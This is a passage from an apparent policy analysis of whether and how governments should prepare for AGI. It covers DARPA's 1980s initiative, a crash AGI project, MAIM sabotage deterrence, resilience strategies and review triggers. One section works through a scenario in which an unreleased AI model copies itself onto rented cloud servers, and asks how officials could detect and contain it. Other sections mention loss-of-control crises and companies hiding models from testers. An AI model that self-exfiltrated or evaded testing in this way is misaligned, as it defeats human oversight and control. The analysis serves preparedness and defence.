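| Autonomous Land Vehicle | A military vehicle that drives itself | Ended early, though a related research vehicle continued |
| Pilot's Associate | An electronic assistant for fighter pilots | Ended early after producing some useful parts |
| Battle management | Software to help naval commanders plan | Two useful systems for the Navy |
| Expert systems | General software that reasons like a specialist | Useful for planning, but never combined into one general system |
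| Computer vision | Software that understands what a camera sees | No consistently reliable method |
| Speech and language | Software that understands people | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Parallel computers | Many processors working on one problem | Worked, but were very hard to program |
| MOSIS | A service that makes chips for researchers | Continued, and kept up with new technology |

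Some people said that DART, a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid everything the initiative spent on AI. Roland and Shiman report this claim without endorsing it, and supporters of such an initiative would have an incentive to repeat it.

The failures all came from committing to military products by set dates. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted such products because Congress and the armed services would pay for them. Robert Kahn, who conceived the initiative, preferred to build up the underlying technology and see what it made possible. The self-driving vehicle depended on computer vision that was not ready on schedule, while the chip service and the parallel computers were useful without it.

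Its managers also kept changing their approach. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to organise the work, and the initiative ended up emphasising high-performance computing instead of machine intelligence.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the money was well spent. In *Computer technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic found few civilian benefits by 2003 but thought it misleading to call the initiative a failure, partly because new military systems can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. Developers also train modern AI on many processors working in parallel, though it is hard to say how much of that DARPA made possible.

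The larger loss may have been what DARPA could have funded instead. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA spent huge sums on AI, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had put the money into networks. DARPA's managers had considered this and left networking out of the initiative at first.

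DARPA was trying to build machine intelligence, so its experience bears more directly on proposals for a government AGI project than on defences against someone else's AGI. It still shows how plans that depend on a milestone can fail. If the Pentagon today designed a weapon that needed AGI by 2030 and AGI came late, the weapon might end up like the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Trained staff and good test facilities would be more like the chip service, because other projects could use them.

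The fourth premise is therefore convincing when officials know what to prepare and the work takes years. It is much weaker when they have to guess what AGI will be like, because they could spend the extra time preparing for the wrong thing.

### Whether AGI distracts from present AI

Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu gave the best-known version of this objection in a 2025 New York Times essay. They feared that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was making it neglect existing technology. In the passages in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025), they contrast data centres costing more than $100 billion with China's use of AI in hospitals, cars, home appliances and farming. They think careful use of existing models could already deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI in science, education and health care.

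The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, also warned that a focus on superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems. In September 2025, two analysts argued in Foreign Policy that the United States should invest at least as much in adopting AI as in AGI. "Racing toward a myth is not sound policy," they wrote, as quoted in Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025).

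CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that pursuing AGI through large language models distracts American companies from practical uses. But it argues that China is pursuing both adoption and AGI, through several technical approaches. If that is right, a government that dropped AGI to focus on adoption would copy only half of China's policy.

Schmidt and Xu also wrote mainly about companies that build AI. A security agency can prepare for AGI without trying to build it, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and Schmidt evidently saw no contradiction in that. Fortune reported that he, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks published a superintelligence strategy in March 2025 that opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI and recommended deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

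The objection is more serious when it concerns staff time. Few officials understand advanced AI, and an expert who is writing plans for 2031 has less time to help a navy use a model it already has. But some work serves both purposes, because people who test models for dangerous abilities also learn how far the armed forces can rely on those models.

The events of 2026 weakened the claim that planning for AGI was distracting American security agencies from adopting AI. The June presidential memorandum aimed to speed up adoption and didn't mention AGI, while Congress gave the Pentagon's AGI committee no staff or budget of its own. Adoption had the money, so if either task was taking resources from the other, adoption was taking them from AGI planning.

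The year's events also weakened one piece of Schmidt and Xu's evidence, a survey in which more than three-quarters of 475 AI researchers thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. Those researchers may still be right about AGI, but AI has since proved famous theorems and sped up AI research. Britain's use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems suggests that Schmidt and Xu's practical advice has held up better.

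### Whether doubt calls for modest steps

Nobody knows whether AGI is possible, so a cautious official might do little to prepare for it. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging present language models won't be enough. He also dismisses the idea, which futurists have promoted since the 1960s, that models will improve themselves until they become superintelligent.

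A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts from similar doubts but reaches a different conclusion. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025) accepts that no one knows how to define AGI or whether people could control it, but argues that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes before it is too late.

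Officials who are unsure whether AGI is possible can't rule it out, so their doubt is a poor reason to do nothing. It does give them good reason to prefer steps that a government can reverse, and it counts against both a crash programme to build AGI first and military strikes to stop a rival from building it, as well as other drastic measures.

Evidence from 2026 made it harder to be confident that AGI is far away. Newport may be right that AGI needs many new ideas, but METR's study at Anthropic suggests that AI is helping researchers work faster. The American government also began to call all AI "Super Intelligence", which strengthened the case for humility about definitions.

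### Whether the forecasters are selling something

Current Affairs advises readers to be wary of predictions from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who grows richer if people believe the company will shape the future. The AI Now Institute describes the success of chatbots as brilliant marketing that made AGI seem imminent. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test.

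Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. A widely believed early date for AGI might attract enough money and talent to bring AGI closer, and government plans based on that date could do the same.

An official can allow for this by ignoring the companies' forecasts. With the LEAP panel's median of 2050, the chance that AGI arrives before the $1 billion system is ready falls from 18% to 11%, and the chance that it arrives while the system is in service falls from 32% to 22%. The smallest loss that would justify the system rises from $3.1 billion to about $4.5 billion. This weakens the case for the system but doesn't eliminate it.

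Current Affairs similarly asks readers to assume there is at least some chance that Amodei is right. Company leaders' fairly good forecasting record up to 2026 also weakened the objection to trusting their forecasts, but they remain poor judges of how much governments should spend on their products.

### Whether agencies can adapt as they go

The economist Robin Hanson asked in 2023 why anyone would design controls for future AI "so far in advance, before we know much" about it. Reason (2023), which quotes Hanson, argues that new technologies usually develop through trial and error and that getting everything right the first time would take superhuman foresight.

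Waiting for more evidence works well when mistakes are small and quick to fix. A company can correct a chatbot's bad answers as users report them, and seeing those answers helps it write better rules. Waiting works less well when repairs take years or the first mistake is a disaster.

Governments also don't always adapt when they have the chance. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single achievement has dramatically changed policy. They therefore doubt that an automatic trip wire would work, and prefer to follow several indicators and reassess plans regularly. Before a surprise comes, an agency that intends to adapt has to hire people who can read those indicators and officials who will act on them.

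In December 2026, officials and companies were able to adapt quickly to weaknesses that AI had helped find in existing encryption because cryptographers had already spent a decade preparing replacements to counter a different threat. Without those replacements, people would have known from the same warning that they were in danger, but they would have had nothing to install.

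## Which security measures depend on AGI being near

The fifth premise of the case for planning, that preparation does not cost or endanger more than it saves, can hold for one measure and fail for another, depending largely on how much each relies on AGI arriving soon. Quantum-resistant encryption turned out to be useful against more than one danger, but a government laboratory created to reach AGI before China would be much harder to repurpose.

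### A government-run crash project

The most ambitious proposal is for the American government to build AGI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made a longer case for urgency that June in a manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. According to Lawfare, he argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage". He was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this view. Events have since supported his early date more than his prediction of a decisive advantage. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected,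 but rival companies have often made similar discoveries at about the same time.

A president might start such a project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential goods. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the government could reserve so much computing power for itself that private companies could no longer train the most advanced models. The companies would still belong to their shareholders. The legal basis is uncertain, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

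The Harrigan amendment proposes only a study of whether the Pentagon should run a project like this. The study would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, defences against Chinese spies, and effects on relations with other countries. It would cost little and might conclude that the project is a bad idea.

The project itself would be worthwhile only if AGI arrived within a fairly narrow window. Suppose it needs three years to assemble its staff, chips and secure site, and Congress then funds it for five. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the chances for two median arrival dates are as follows.

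| Median date for AGI | AGI arrives before the project is ready | AGI arrives during the five funded years | AGI arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 2040 | 14% | 19% | 67% |

Under the earlier median forecast, AGI is more likely to arrive before the project is ready than while it is running. The project will probably run out of money before AGI arrives if the later forecast is right. Supporters could reply that the project would bring AGI forward, and that the government could take over companies' work instead of starting from nothing. But faster success would leave the project's staff less time to make AGI safe.

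Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the project should exist, but warns that a careless one could damage national security more than leaving AI to private companies. The suggested safeguards include a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, and a right for both leaders and technical staff to call an emergency pause. The leaders should also be willing to stop racing if they find they can't build AGI safely, though that would be a hard decision for people ordered to beat China.

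### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI. They object that its supporters expect rivals to "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). They think China might retaliate instead, perhaps with a cyberattack.

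Their own strategy would use the threat of such retaliation to keep the peace. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Mazarr describes its four steps in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* before criticising them.

1. A state begins a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. Its rival feels threatened whether the project goes well or badly, because the state might use superintelligence to dominate it or might lose control of the system.
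3. The rival sabotages the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme case, by destroying data centres.
4. Because every state expects this response, none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues combine this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive with other states. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say a standoff like this could become the default if governments agree on nothing better. They say it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it, and they think governments could improve both abilities.

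Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the attack.

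MAIM also differs from its Cold War model in requiring both sides to remain able to strike first. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither gained by attacking early. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that this requirement of MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks and present MAIM largely as a description of what frightened states would do anyway. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended it in a reply to critics. The proposal offers an answer to Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets, since a saboteur who corrupts one important training run doesn't need to bomb every data centre. But the developer could restart the run, so covert sabotage may only delay a determined state.

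Their answer on when to attack is weaker. The danger sign they emphasise is an attempt to let AI do AI research without people. By late 2026 American companies were moving towards this gradually, so a Chinese official would have struggled to choose which month to issue an ultimatum.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat also works only if the leaders it is meant to deter already believe in it. A leader who hasn't heard of MAIM, or thinks it is a bluff, will not be deterred. The paper also expects any such standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a developer needs. It opposes racing as well, which it considers likely to cause escalation.

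AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a plan from several of the people behind AI 2027, describes a more cooperative version. In it, countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make themselves able to destroy one another's computing power. They also make all AI research public, which would remove much of the guesswork that worries Mazarr. But the threat can work only after the United States and China reach an agreement.

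The later AGI arrives, the longer a threat of sabotage has to lead to an attack by mistake. If there is a 2% chance each year that a false alarm leads to an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 10% over five years and about 40% over 25 years (1 − 0.98^25). A government that adopted MAIM because it expected AGI by 2030 would need a way to end the standoff if AGI hadn't arrived by then.

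### How preparing for a race can start one

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition over AI will lead to war only if leaders acquire a reason to attack and decide that attacking is better than accepting their situation. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war out of desperation, with disastrous results.

China may currently have no such reason. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy the results and make better use of them. Sabotage would interfere with this plan. Mazarr likewise finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat in AI. An American crash project could change China's view, particularly if officials justified it by saying the winner would dominate the world.

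In December 2025, RAND compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

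Now suppose that each country that races adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, lowering each country's expected payoff by d. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 − d from racing and 3 from holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 − 2d from racing and 1 − d from holding back. In both cases, holding back is better if d is greater than 1. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks such as misuse and loss of control to a more detailed model and also finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

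Leaders decide whether to race based on the payoffs they expect, so an official who exaggerates the gains from AGI makes racing look better to both countries. Mueller therefore advises a leading state with an anxious rival not to oversell AGI. The government has limited influence over these expectations, because AI companies attract investors by overselling it.

Such beliefs shaped players' advice in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* reports that the players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Without that ability, a president would have to choose between racing and restraint based on an adviser's hunch.

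### Measures that help on any date

A robust measure is worth taking whether AGI comes soon, late or never. Better protection for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is probably robust because current models can already find serious flaws in software and cryptography. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to develop it. Companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights, according to Hastings-Woodhouse.

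However, strict security slows researchers down and can make it harder for outside testers to examine a model. It could also worry a rival that had been counting on theft to keep up, so governments may need to reassure that rival, for example through talks about shared dangers.

Officials also need to be able to test models themselves, whatever they believe about AGI. The American government has begun classified testing under the June 2026 order, but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the scheme for having no established criteria for choosing its "trusted partners". It proposes that the national standards institute write these criteria and that federally funded research centres assess the tests. Both changes would also help the armed forces decide which ordinary AI products to trust.

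Incident reporting is even cheaper, and officials can copy systems they already have. Since 1959, American agencies have used CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in its first year CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar channel for a government AGI project, and it could also carry reports from private companies.

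Companies could report at regular intervals, whenever they increase a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. Companies already use it to schedule their own tests, but at different thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI tested after every doubling, while Google DeepMind waited for a sixfold increase. Officials would want to hear about an ability well before it was dangerous enough to justify stopping work.

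Defences against cyberattacks and disease protect people from human attackers and natural outbreaks as well as from AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players prioritised stronger critical infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience helps in good AI futures as well as bad ones, since a country that recovers quickly from accidents can adopt AI with less risk.

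Biological defence may be a good area for cooperation with rivals. Fearon points out that the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and expects leading AI states to have a similar interest in dangerous biology. Checking compliance would be much harder than with nuclear weapons, because scientists need many of the same tools to develop medicines.

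A government can set up a direct line to a rival's AI officials within months. The line would be valuable to a president who, as in the Robot Insurgency exercise, had to find out quickly whether China was behind an attack or was also a victim of it. But officials would still need time to build enough trust for each side to believe the other. Mueller warns that a country's reputation changes slowly and that foreign leaders pay more attention to actions than to words.

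### The AGI Rideout strategy

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to counter new weapons that use AI more quickly. They would not restrict the pace of AI development.

The strategy is partly a response to how many things must go right for a race to succeed. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the strategy, lists five: the United States reaches AGI first, benefits quickly, avoids a preventive attack, keeps its advantage, and manages the disruption to society. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is only about a third (0.8^5). They are probably connected, which would raise the figure, but a government would still be taking a large risk.

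The post's author praises this reasoning but has several objections to the strategy. The most serious is that AI might improve itself so quickly that a country could survive the transition and still end up powerless. Hardened data centres would be little use against a rival that invented new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence suggests that this danger is limited for the United States, but not for countries without nuclear weapons.

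Another objection, made in the blog, is that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves on intelligence. They doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet they would create a national intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early. But the two tasks differ. An army that develops AI-guided missiles has to build them, test them and train soldiers to use them, which spies and satellites can watch. The objection is stronger for hacking tools, which a small team can develop in secret.

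The critic has a better case on cost than Frelinger and Mueller, who describe their strategy as relatively cheap. Spreading out data centres, duplicating equipment and creating a new response agency would all cost money and might slow American companies down. Mueller accepted in the 2025 collection that such defences can be expensive and that companies would resist them if they saw no need. Some of this spending would be hard to justify unless attacks on data centres seemed likely, so the case for Rideout depends more on when AGI arrives than the case for incident reporting does.

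Mazarr has proposed a similar strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI projects. It assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. AI in late 2026 is clearly uneven, but the recent acceleration of AI research makes it less certain that the steps will be slow.

RAND's *Freedom of Action*, published in September 2026, is a broader plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its advice as spending money now to keep options open, from American dominance to a verified global halt. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares present American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seat belts or brakes. The plan lets a president delay choosing between these options, but the president still needs to estimate when AI will become dangerous. If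 that is soon, the plan favours buying time and building defences. If it is distant, the case for faster development is stronger.

### Planning for a crisis without a date

In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to choose emergency powers and equipment without predicting AGI. They describe each government capability as an action and a target, such as containing a deployment, which means cutting off an AI system that is already running. They then ask how useful each one would be in many different crises.

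In their case, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They divide the crisis into moments and look for the first one that passes three tests: the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the action can reach its target. In the first hour, the capability is needed, but nobody in government knows that. If a cloud company reports a suspicious customer two days later, officials then know they should act, but they can reach the copies only if they can identify the right computers and order the company to shut them down.

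The raters then judge the action on four points, none of which requires a forecast of AGI. Its effectiveness might be high if one company has all the copies and low if some have reached another country. It is necessary if the response would fail without it, which seems likely here. Its side effects could be serious if hospitals use the same computers. Finally, the raters ask whether a competent government could improvise it in time. If not, the government needs to prepare, perhaps by passing a law that allows emergency shutdowns, keeping an up-to-date contact at each cloud company and practising the procedure.

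Officials can use the same ratings to rank capabilities under different rules. A government that wants to avoid regret would count the crises in which a capability is needed, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects, while one that cares only about decisive actions would count those in which the capability changes the outcome. In the pilot, organising institutions for a response ranked near the top under most rules but was decisive in only 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployment was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

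Raters in the pilot found that governments would need a capability but could not improvise it in 62% of cases involving loss of control, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The pilot was small, so this ranking could easily change, but it suggests where existing agencies might help most. In some loss-of-control crises, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. Appointing a lead agency for each kind of crisis would be a cheap first step.

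The method still depends partly on forecasts. Mengesha and colleagues found that every scenario in their library fitted at least two of Britain's five possible futures for 2030, but very few fitted Slow Burn, in which AI progresses least. Someone who expects slow progress could reasonably give many of these preparations a lower priority. The method also doesn't include a way to decide when officials should start on the more expensive ones.

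### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event that officials agree in advance will start a review or a response. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that should make planners reconsider the assumption that AGI is far away. The first is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the second is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

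By early December 2026, AI had met the software trigger on a loose reading but probably not on a strict one. METR's November chart showed that the best models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about a working week. Such models will also complete some two-week tasks, which is enough for the loose reading. If the trigger requires success on two-week tasks at least half the time, the length of task that models can complete must double roughly once more, which would happen around March 2027 if the latest pace continues. A trigger that requires 80% reliability, or success on projects without clear instructions, would be met later.

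No public evidence shows that AI has met the research trigger. The closest published measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that its models led, which had passed 26% by August and may now be much higher. The share they substantially automated may be different. Another company might count the same work differently and report a much larger or smaller share.

METR can observe the software trigger by testing any model it has access to, but only the companies can observe the research trigger directly. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure automation in a standard way, but recognise that a company that reports a high figure may attract regulators' attention while its competitors stay silent. They suggest an industry agreement or government help with sharing the information. The auditors that companies are to hire under the White House accord could check the figures,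 if their contracts allow it.

A company that wanted to hide its progress could keep its best model away from testers or choose a flattering way to count. Officials could look for indirect signs, such as a sudden change in how the company uses its chips, though Sarma and colleagues expect these to be far less reliable than internal records. Employees may be the best source. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes legal protection for staff who report what they reasonably believe is a danger, even if they can't prove that it is specific and substantial. The proposal is for a government project, but staff at private companies would need similar protection.

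An agency might also see that AI has met a trigger and do nothing. Mengesha and colleagues warn that people can block action by disputing where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it. They want governments to decide beforehand who will act and with what authority. An agency could go further and reverse the logic of Britain's ten-year rule. The agency's assumption that AGI is distant would expire when AI met the trigger, unless a named official renewed it in writing and explained why.

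The response should be modest at first, because a single indicator can be wrong. Meeting the software trigger might require a review within 30 days, while an agency could hold off on costly budget changes until several indicators agree. Yearly reviews would be too slow, because if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year.

### Comparing the measures

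The fifth premise holds fairly well for measures governments would want for today's AI anyway, but it fails for a crash project or a threat of sabotage unless AGI is both near and decisive. Even then, these two measures could provoke the conflict their supporters hope to avoid. The lead times below are rough estimates, and "regret" means what a government would lose if AGI came decades later than expected.

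| Measure | Lead time | Dependence on a near date | Regret if AGI is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crash project | Several years | Very high | Very high: wasted money and chips, and perhaps a needless race |
| Threat to sabotage a rival's AI | Months for cyberattacks, years for a credible overall threat | High | High: decades of possible false alarms |
| Rideout: dispersed and hardened AI industry | Several years | Moderate | Moderate: slower and more expensive AI, but better protection from other attacks |
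| Protection of model weights | Years against the most capable states | Low | Low: some lost research speed |
| Government testing of models | One to two years | Low | Low: the staff can test ordinary AI |
| Incident reporting | Months | Low | Very low |
| Cyber and biological defence | Months to a decade | Low | Low: useful against hackers and natural disease |
| Crisis communication with rivals | Months to set up, years to build trust | Low | Very low |
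| Capability-based planning for AI crises | About a year | Low, but higher for the most extreme crises | Low: mostly staff time |
| Triggers for reviewing plans | Months | Low | Very low, if the first response is only a review |
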